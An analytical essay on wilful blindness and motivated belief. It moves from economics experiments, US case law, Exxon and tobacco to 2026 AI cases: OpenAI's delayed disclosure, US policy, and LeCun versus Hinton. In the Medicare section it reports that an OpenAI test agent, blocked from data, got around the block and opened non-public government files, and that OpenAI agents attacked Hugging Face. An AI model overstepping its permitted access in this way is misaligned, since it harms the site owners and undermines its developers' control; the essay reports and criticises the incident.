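In another version, participants still knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out, at no cost, but 44 per cent chose not to. When the amounts were the same as before, only about 38 per cent of participants chose B.

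The fall from 74 to 38 per cent suggests that about a third of people are generous when they know their choice would hurt someone, but selfish when they can avoid finding out. The groups were small, and some participants may not have bothered to click. But Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. Both experiments involved only a few dollars, so they cannot show how often executives or ministers behave this way.

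Whole organisations can avoid knowing things too. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) explains this with a model in which people's expectations about the future affect how they feel now. Bad news helps them make better decisions but is unpleasant, so they sometimes misread or forget it. Whether this denial spreads depends on how each person's mistakes affect the others.

Suppose an engineer sees signs that her company's main product is dangerous. If she accepts them, she can prepare for trouble, which is worth 3 points to her. But she will also dread the coming losses, which takes away half a point for every point she expects to lose. If her colleagues are realists, they will fix the product and she will expect to lose only 4 points. The dread then takes away 2 points, so she is better off accepting the signs. If her colleagues are in denial, they will keep selling the product and she will expect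 to lose 10 points. The dread then takes away 5 points, so she is better off ignoring them.

Her colleagues are in the same position. The same people with the same evidence could therefore settle into either realism or denial. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion". When people instead benefit from their colleagues' delusions, those delusions make them more realistic. In a hierarchy, employees tend to take their beliefs from their leaders, whose mistakes can hurt them most. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* similarly observes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it.

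Bénabou quotes, for example, the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia and blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". This kind of denial is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake, because investigators know after a disaster which warning mattered, but the people who missed it may have had to pick it out from hundreds of false alarms. If the model is right, though, an organisation could ignore a serious danger for years without anyone in it lying.

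### What the law counts as knowing

Many laws punish only people who know what they are doing, so courts have long had to deal with people who arrange not to know. In 1882, an American judge told a jury that a man can't close his eyes to every source of information and then offer his ignorance as an excuse.

The leading modern definition of wilful blindness comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to make a deep fryer for the American market. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its appearance. SEB had made that fryer for sale outside the United States, so it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent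 and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

The Court decided against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that he could see no reason to keep the lawyer in the dark except to be able to claim ignorance later. He set two conditions for wilful blindness. The person has to think it highly probable that something is true, and has to do something deliberate to avoid confirming it. Alito distinguished this from recklessness and negligence, which are less serious. The example of a developer that releases an AI model without testing whether it could help someone make a virus shows the difference:

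| State of mind | What it requires | The developer that skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to notice a substantial and unjustified risk that one should have noticed | Nobody thought about viruses, though a careful developer would have |
| Recklessness | Knowing about such a risk and going ahead | Managers knew that the model might help someone make a virus |
| Wilful blindness | Thinking something highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | Managers thought the model would very probably fail, and cancelled the test to avoid a failing result |
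| Knowledge | Knowing the fact | Managers saw a failing result |

A lower court had required only that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Alito thought this was too broad, because someone who merely doesn't ask has made no effort to stay ignorant. By the same reasoning, a government that has never funded research on a danger is not wilfully blind, but one that cancels a study because it expects bad news might be.

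Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that wilful blindness isn't knowledge, since someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that it is always as blameworthy as knowledge. For example, a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying may not be as guilty as one who knowingly helps a client lie. But Kennedy agreed that jurors can't observe anyone's mind directly and often have to infer knowledge from conduct, including attempts to get rid of evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court had never before accepted wilful blindness in place of knowledge, and that the new standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

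The legal definition of wilful blindness is too narrow for catastrophes. A manager who sees a 5 per cent chance that a product will kill thousands of people, and cancels a test so that he won't have to act on the result, is deliberately neglecting the risk. But he isn't wilfully blind in Alito's sense, because 5 per cent is not a high probability. The law also has no separate category for motivated belief, so the factory manager who never reads the second report is probably negligent at most.

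### What Exxon's scientists told its managers

In 2015, journalists published internal documents in which scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned its executives about global warming as early as 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, and the other four came from outside research that they reported. Supran and colleagues checked the accuracy of each projection against the temperatures that followed, up to 2019.

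Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. Twelve did so after Supran and colleagues allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual pressures on the climate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

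The company's public statements were very different:

| Subject | Inside the company | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether fossil fuels warm the planet | None of its scientists' reports suggested that human-caused warming would not happen | A company report in 2000 claimed that science could not yet confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels |
| Quality of climate models | In 1985, an Exxon scientist called the company's modelling "state of the art" | In 2013, the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" |
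| Effect of more carbon dioxide | A 1982 projection implied that 600 parts per million would cause 1.3°C more warming than 450 | In 2015, Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the effects of those two levels would differ |

Without the internal documents, an outsider could have read these statements as honest doubts about a young science. The documents showed that the company's own scientists had clearly warned its managers. They also included a 1988 memo recommending that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, although its scientists' projections were about as uncertain as everyone else's.

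The documents are weaker evidence about any one executive. Managers who read a briefing in 1982 were not necessarily the people who spoke for the company 20 or 30 years later, and an executive can sincerely distrust his own scientists' projections, even if they later prove accurate. Five of the 12 documents with projections were scientific papers that anyone could read, so the company did not keep all of its research secret. Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies, and support campaigns to sell shares in them. This is a reason to check how they chose the public statements, but it doesn't affect the comparison of projections with temperatures.

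### What tobacco companies kept private

The evidence against the tobacco companies went further, because it covered both what they knew and how they planned to deny it. CNN Money (2006) reported that the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 to plan a response to the public's growing fear of cancer. According to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, the companies agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as safer than their competitors'. Their public relations firm wrote in a memo that nobody would claim a brand was less likely to cause "you-know-what".

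In January 1954, US tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said that smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer and that scientists needed to do more research. They kept to this position for more than 40 years. An honest sceptic in 1954 could have written the same advertisement, so readers could not tell whether the companies believed it.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person over nine months and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, she ruled that the companies had defrauded smokers for decades. Internal papers showed that the companies accepted that smoking causes disease while denying it in public. They also knew that nicotine was addictive and designed cigarettes to keep smokers addicted.

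The companies also understood that people who switch to low-tar cigarettes make up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, and for some time they understood this better than public health officials did. They still marketed these cigarettes to people worried about their health. They feared that their own research on second-hand smoke would produce unfavourable results, so they jointly set up a seemingly independent research centre to coordinate and fund that research.

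Kessler did not accept every accusation, finding that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. She also could not see every document, because company employees and lawyers had destroyed some of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* reports that she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million in 2004 after 11 of its executives and officers violated rules on preserving evidence, including her own order.

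On appeal, the companies raised an objection that applies to any large organisation: in the *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, they argued that Kessler had inferred an intent to defraud from their "collective knowledge". R.J. Reynolds (2010) later told the Supreme Court that the statements were opinions about ongoing scientific disputes, and that nobody had shown that any individual had said something he believed to be false.

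Suppose a chemist knows that a product is dangerous, and a press officer who hasn't seen her findings tells reporters that it is safe. The company's files contradict its public statement, but neither of them has lied. If a director read the chemist's report and kept it from the press officer, however, the director deceived the public. An investigator therefore has to find out who knew the truth and who decided what the public would hear, not only whether the truth was in the company's files.

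Neither case can show how often people who play down a risk know better, because journalists had little reason to write about companies whose files contained only sincere doubts. Kessler's judgment also came 52 years after the tobacco companies' advertisement, so anyone deciding what to do about a risk now will usually need to rely on less conclusive evidence.

### Signs that people don't believe what they say

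The best sign of deliberate neglect is a difference between what someone says in private and in public. An executive who calls a danger serious in a memo and denies it a week later can't plausibly claim an honest disagreement, unless he learned something in between. But companies pay some people to imagine the worst, so a safety engineer's memo may describe a scenario she thinks unlikely. She may also exaggerate a danger to protect her budget. Executives who expect a lawsuit may avoid writing anything down. If someone's private and public statements match, that proves only sincerity, as with the factory manager, who would write the same thing in his diary that he tells the press.

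Actions can contradict a stated belief too. The cigarette companies denied that nicotine was addictive, yet they studied how to deliver enough of it to keep people smoking. They would have had little reason to do this if they had believed their own denials.

Many actions that seem to contradict a stated belief have innocent explanations. Someone who calls a danger grave and still contributes to it, as several AI developers do, may sincerely believe that stopping while others continue would make things worse. Such a contradiction is good evidence of deliberate neglect only if the action would make no sense to someone who held the stated belief.

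Refusing a cheap test can also reveal what someone thinks. Suppose a test costs almost nothing, a pass would bring in $10 million of business from cautious customers, and a failure would cost $200 million in delays. A manager who sees a 1 per cent chance of failure expects to gain about $8 million from testing, while one who sees a 20 per cent chance expects to lose $32 million. Refusing makes financial sense only if she puts the chance of failure above about 5 per cent. A manager who publicly calls the danger negligible but refuses such a test is probably more worried than she admits.

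However, a safe product can fail a bad test. If the manager thinks the test wrongly fails one safe product in ten, she expects to lose $11 million by running it, no matter how safe she thinks her product is. Outsiders also rarely know how much a company would gain or lose. A refusal is more suspicious if the manager had praised the test before, or if she also stops others from running it at their own expense.

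### Signs that interests shape what people believe

A person with a motivated belief may pass all of these checks because she means what she says. Double standards are more likely to reveal her bias. In 2001, ExxonMobil dismissed a graph of human-caused warming because its error bars were "huge". A year earlier, the company had speculated that the sun, volcanoes or El Niño might explain the warming, without holding those explanations to the same standard.

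People can demand more from unwelcome evidence without being biased. Someone who has read 20 good studies that found a chemical safe has reason to check the twenty-first more carefully if it finds the opposite. People may also demand stronger proof because they think a mistaken ban would do more harm than a mistaken approval. The fairest way to check for bias is to compare how people judge two studies that use the same methods and reach opposite conclusions. It is even better to ask people which methods they trust before they know the results.

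Another sign is how people respond as evidence builds up. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and Kessler found that the tobacco companies still weren't admitting the harm in 2005. Failing to change one's mind over a shorter period is much weaker evidence of deliberate neglect. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate about AI barely changed their forecasts after eight weeks, and there is little reason to doubt their sincerity. A stronger sign is when someone says in advance what evidence would persuade her, gets it, and then asks for something else.

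The most direct way to detect motivated belief is to see whether someone's view changes when their interests do. The tobacco company Liggett eventually broke with its competitors and admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. It also helped the federal and state governments pursue their claims against the other companies, so by then it had less to gain from denial.

But we can't tell from Liggett's admission whether its managers had been lying before or had sincerely believed what suited them. The change could also have come from new evidence that appeared around the same time. The case of someone who takes a new job for family reasons and then changes her mind about her old industry would be better evidence, since her opinions didn't prompt the move.

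It also helps to ask for a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. Exxon's scientists gave a date by which human-caused warming should be detectable, so anyone who saw their estimates could check them. In 2004, ExxonMobil said publicly that uncertainty still limited what anyone could determine about the human role in recent warming, a statement too vague for any temperature reading to disprove.

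People can have honest reasons for refusing to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They could still say what they expect to see in the next two years if they are right. A forecast makes a convenient belief harder to keep after events contradict it, though it doesn't prove that its author is unbiased.

### Combining the evidence

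Most of these signs are weak individually, but they can be combined using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. For each sign, one can estimate how many times more likely it would be if a company were neglecting a risk deliberately than if it weren't. Multiplying the odds of deliberate neglect by that number gives the new odds.

Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, someone thinks the odds that a company is deliberately neglecting a risk are 1 to 3. She then learns that it skipped a cheap test, which she considers twice as likely if the neglect is deliberate. Later, a journalist publishes a private memo in which a director admits a risk that he has denied in public. She considers such a memo 15 times as likely if the neglect is deliberate. All of these numbers are assumptions:

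| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds of deliberate neglect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| The company skipped a cheap test | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| A director privately admitted a risk he denied in public | 15 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The skipped test alone still leaves deliberate neglect less likely than not. The memo shifts the odds more than the test does. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 30, perhaps because the company had an excellent record, would reach only 50 per cent with the same evidence.

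The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. This means that once we know whether the neglect was deliberate, learning that the company skipped the test doesn't change the probability that the memo exists. That would be false if the director wrote the memo to explain why he was cancelling the test. If the skipped test and the memo together were only 15 times as likely under deliberate neglect, the odds would be 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. The error can be much larger if the only evidence a journalist finds is two emails that both repeat the director's admission. Treating them as one piece of evidence gives odds of 5 to 1, but treating them as independent gives 75 to 1.

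If a thorough search finds no such memo, the probability of deliberate neglect should fall. Suppose investigators would find one in 30 per cent of cases of deliberate neglect and in 2 per cent of other cases. Failing to find one would then lower the probability from 40 to about 32 per cent. Someone who takes the missing memo as proof of a cover-up is treating both results of the search as evidence of guilt. If nobody has been able to search the company's files, the lack of a memo should not change the probability.

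The greatest danger is that people will judge their opponents more harshly than their friends. Suppose two observers both start with odds of 1 to 3 that a company deliberately neglected a risk, and both see the same skipped test and the same memo. One likes the company. She thinks the skipped test is 1.2 times as likely under deliberate neglect as under honest disagreement, and the memo three times as likely, so she puts the probability of deliberate neglect at 55 per cent. The other dislikes the company, uses ratios of 4 and 15, and arrives at 95 per cent. Both calculated correctly, and both may sincerely believe their ratios, but if they chose them because they wanted a particular conclusion, their judgements about the company's motives are also motivated beliefs.

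One precaution is to choose the numbers before learning whom the evidence concerns. When that isn't possible, one can imagine the same evidence about someone on one's own side. A critic who finds a company's skipped test damning should ask what she would think if a campaign group she supports had declined to check a frightening statistic in its fundraising letters. If she would excuse the group because its staff were busy, she should consider that the company's staff might have been busy too.

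## The tests applied to a company, a government and two scientists

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until September. The dates are well documented, but outsiders have to infer the reason for the delay from the company's behaviour.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the site blocked the agent from some of the data, it got around the block and opened non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

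Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges these messages in chronological order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, and the company then starts reviewing old tests and training runs for similar behaviour. |
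| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach internally. |
| Early September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security flaw and takes the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
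| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, tells a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. This was neglect by the standard Kwon himself applied in October, but OpenAI had no clear legal duty to give notice sooner. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the government.

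A badly designed process would explain how the notice arrived. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 am, Australian time, to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. An engineer who had found a flaw in someone else's website might well use such an inbox out of habit. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter. Altman also admitted to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

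Kwon mainly attributed the delay to caution. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him saying "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. OpenAI had billions of runs to search, and a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. But Services Australia needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw after reading the email. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, which Kwon now agrees would have been better. Anthropic told the same hearing that it would notify the authorities within days, but that is easy to promise because it has found no such breach in Australia.

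Caution also doesn't explain why the company chose the inbox it did. After spending a month establishing the facts, a careful company would normally make sure the right person received them.

OpenAI also had an interest in waiting, because it was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack and wanted Australia to change its copyright law so that developers could train models there. Altman met Marles about a week before the email and about three weeks after the security team had recorded the breach. The public doesn't know whether Altman knew about the breach and said nothing, but if he did, process and caution would be weak excuses.

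But a company determined to hide the breach wouldn't have sent the email. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI also found the breach by looking for its own agents' misbehaviour, which is the opposite of wilful blindness. By October, it was spending more than $500,000 a day on that search. OpenAI could still have acted out of self-interest. It may have expected outside investigators to find the breach eventually, and a company that decides to confess can still choose a convenient time.

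Knowing when OpenAI told other organisations about similar incidents would help explain its delay. If it also took a month to tell small companies with no power over it, a slow process would be the most likely explanation. If it told them within days but kept a government waiting while lobbying that government, self-interest would be much more plausible.

### What the Australian inquiries have found

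The government ordered a rapid review of the breach in September and published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not its findings. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Their judgement is about what the company did and does not explain why it did so.

Services Australia helped to run the review, although its own response was part of the events. News of the breach took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He may only have wanted time to finish checking the agency's logs. But if an OpenAI manager had written the same message, many people would have taken it as evidence of a cover-up.

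It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* claims that the agent broke no current law, while ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) calls this unclear. The police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not mean that they cleared OpenAI.

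The recommendations would help whichever explanation is right. The government will consider a fixed deadline for reporting incidents, which would leave less room for slow processes and excessive caution. It will also consider protecting companies that report promptly, so that they have less to lose by being honest. It is considering a new criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Albanese plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 that would create a regulator with the power to impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

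Australian ministers have interests as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites an August survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, so being tough on OpenAI is probably popular. But the government also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, which may be one reason Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" but also "minor" in terms of privacy.

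### Documents from court cases

OpenAI's internal messages between 12 August and 10 September would be the best evidence of its motives. Two American lawsuits have made public documents that could settle this kind of question, but neither lawsuit concerns the Medicare breach.

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its founding promise to operate as a non-profit. In January 2026, the court released parts of a diary that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept in 2017. He wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and then became a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI says that Musk quoted the diary out of context. The entry is evidence that Brockman saw a possible gap between what the founders might say and do. However, it concerns OpenAI's structure, and someone can mislead a donor about that while being sincere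 about the dangers of AI.

The other case, which is closer to this report's subject, is New Mexico's lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages in the court file about Meta's AI companions, chatbots that can act as a friend or partner. Safety staff had warned that the companions could have sexual conversations with minors. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused and said the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents.

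If the messages are accurate, ignorance can't explain why Meta released the companions without those controls. But the messages are a second-hand account of Zuckerberg's decision. He may have rejected the controls because he thought the warnings were exaggerated, or because he expected the controls to reduce use of a new product. This case also concerns present harm to individual children, which a company could neglect while taking catastrophic risks seriously, or the other way round.

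Employees could provide evidence about OpenAI without a lawsuit if they felt safe enough to speak. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers, after OpenAI fired safety researchers.

### The Trump administration

The American government's position is easier to trace because President Trump and his officials have explained it in public. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into several organisations, Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports two of his reasons, that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI.

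On 29 September, the heads of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that the United States could address the dangers better if it led.

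The task force is a small change from refusing guardrails. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how the government learns about breaches and hacks, the same weakness that Australia found. But it will only recommend improvements there that are possible under existing powers, so the review may not lead to a legal duty to report.

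The law enforcement argument, one of the administration's stated reasons, applies to a criminal who uses AI to steal, but not to the incidents that prompted the debate, in which agents did things their developers had not intended. The Medicare breach had no obvious criminal to arrest, and the Australian police didn't begin an investigation.

The argument about China is more serious, and officials could sincerely believe it. But it is hard to reconcile with the chip licences, which supporters defend as keeping China dependent on American technology. Officials may believe both arguments, but both conveniently lead to the policy that American technology companies prefer.

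People who suspect the administration's motives point to its donors and advisers. David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still advise Trump on AI. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, was a managing partner at a16z before he joined the government. All three come from businesses that could lose money under strict rules.

But the administration's position is older than most of these connections. In January 2017, Trump ordered agencies to remove two regulations for every new one, whatever the industry. In November 2020, his budget office told agencies not to take a "precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard. The large political donations from AI investors came later, mostly from 2024 onwards, so Trump would probably have opposed strict AI rules without them.

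Donors could still have made the president less willing to reconsider. When the budget office wrote its guidance, no AI agent could break into a government website on its own initiative. The evidence of danger has grown a great deal since then, but policy has advanced only to a voluntary accord and a task force. A president with a settled dislike of regulation might have responded the same way without those donors, so the slow response doesn't show that they held him back.

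Trump has acknowledged some AI risks. In February 2024 he said AI was maybe "the most dangerous thing out there", with deepfakes mainly in mind. In May 2025 he signed a law that made it a crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI. The law protects individuals from a present harm and places duties on websites, but it doesn't slow the development of new models. This suggests that the administration will act on AI risks when the victims are easy to picture and developers lose little. It is much less clear whether anyone in the White House privately believes that AI could cause a catastrophe.

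By December 2026, the Republicans' defeat in the November elections had not visibly changed the administration's approach. The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027. If it recommends binding rules, critics will say that the administration listened only after losing votes, but the breaches of 2026 would be an equally good reason for the change. If it doesn't, that would be some evidence that electoral interests matter less to this president than his critics assume.

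### LeCun and Hinton

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have had similar careers but disagree strongly about the risk of human extinction from AI. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the 1980s. Both helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio. Both joined large technology companies in 2013, Hinton at Google and LeCun at Facebook (now Meta). Hinton said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, while LeCun considers an asteroid more likely to cause it.

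LeCun's opinion has been stable. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, because evolution gave humans that desire and nobody needs to build it into a machine. This view suited Meta, which released many of its models for anyone to download and would have suffered from restrictions. But LeCun didn't simply adopt his employer's opinions, since he also insisted for years that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending billions of dollars on them.

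He left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, a start-up developing a different kind of AI that learns how the physical world works. Leaving didn't make him more worried about AI's dangers. This counts against the idea that his salary at Meta explained his views, but it is a weak test because his interests hardly changed. Strict rules can hurt a start-up even more than they hurt Meta, and his new company benefits if investors doubt large language models. He had published the plan for this kind of AI in 2022, so his doubts about language models came before the business. It is harder to say whether he would have dismissed the danger before joining Facebook, since superintelligence became a prominent public issue only in 2014.

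Hinton's opinion did change. In 2015, *The New Yorker* reported that Hinton, then at Google, had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He was already gloomy about how governments would use it, and when Bostrom asked why he continued his research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". By early 2023, he thought AI might surpass people within 20 years. One reason was that Google's language model could explain why a joke was funny. Another was that many copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, which human brains can't do.

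Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He says the evidence changed his mind before he decided to leave, but the public learned of both at the same time, so the order depends on his word. He was also 75 and had little to lose by retiring, and his warnings have brought him much attention. But he doesn't only say what his admirers expect. In 2025 he became somewhat more hopeful, suggesting that developers might be able to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child.

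LeCun and Hinton have each made a prediction that failed. LeCun underestimated what language models could learn. In January 2022, he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models could answer that question within about a year. He still doubts language models, though he could reasonably say that one wrong example doesn't refute his whole argument. Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would replace experts. In 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists. He later admitted that he had spoken too broadly.

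LeCun also questions his opponents' motives. In November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a largely automated spying campaign, he accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models "out of existence". By the same reasoning, critics could dismiss his reassurances because he runs an AI company. A better response would be to check whether Anthropic's report was accurate. Nothing in LeCun's or Hinton's record suggests that either man privately believes the opposite of what he says.

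### The cases side by side

The last column judges whether Hinton's alarm is sincere, since nobody accuses him of neglecting the risk.

| Test | OpenAI's delay | Trump administration | LeCun | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do private statements contradict public ones? | Cannot tell without the messages from August | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, though he said he could speak more freely after leaving Google |
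| Do actions contradict the stated reason? | Partly: a month of checking ended in an email to a public inbox | Partly: chip sales fit badly with fear of China | No | Partly: he kept building AI while gloomy about its use |
| Did they avoid finding out? | No: OpenAI searched for breaches | Cannot tell before the task force reports | Cannot tell | No sign of it |
| Did new evidence change their position? | Yes, but only after public criticism | Slightly | Hardly | Yes, by his own account |
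| Did their position change with their interests? | Cannot tell | Mostly no: it is older than the AI donations | No, but his interests hardly changed | No, by his own account |
| Is the stated view sincere? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Probably | Probably |
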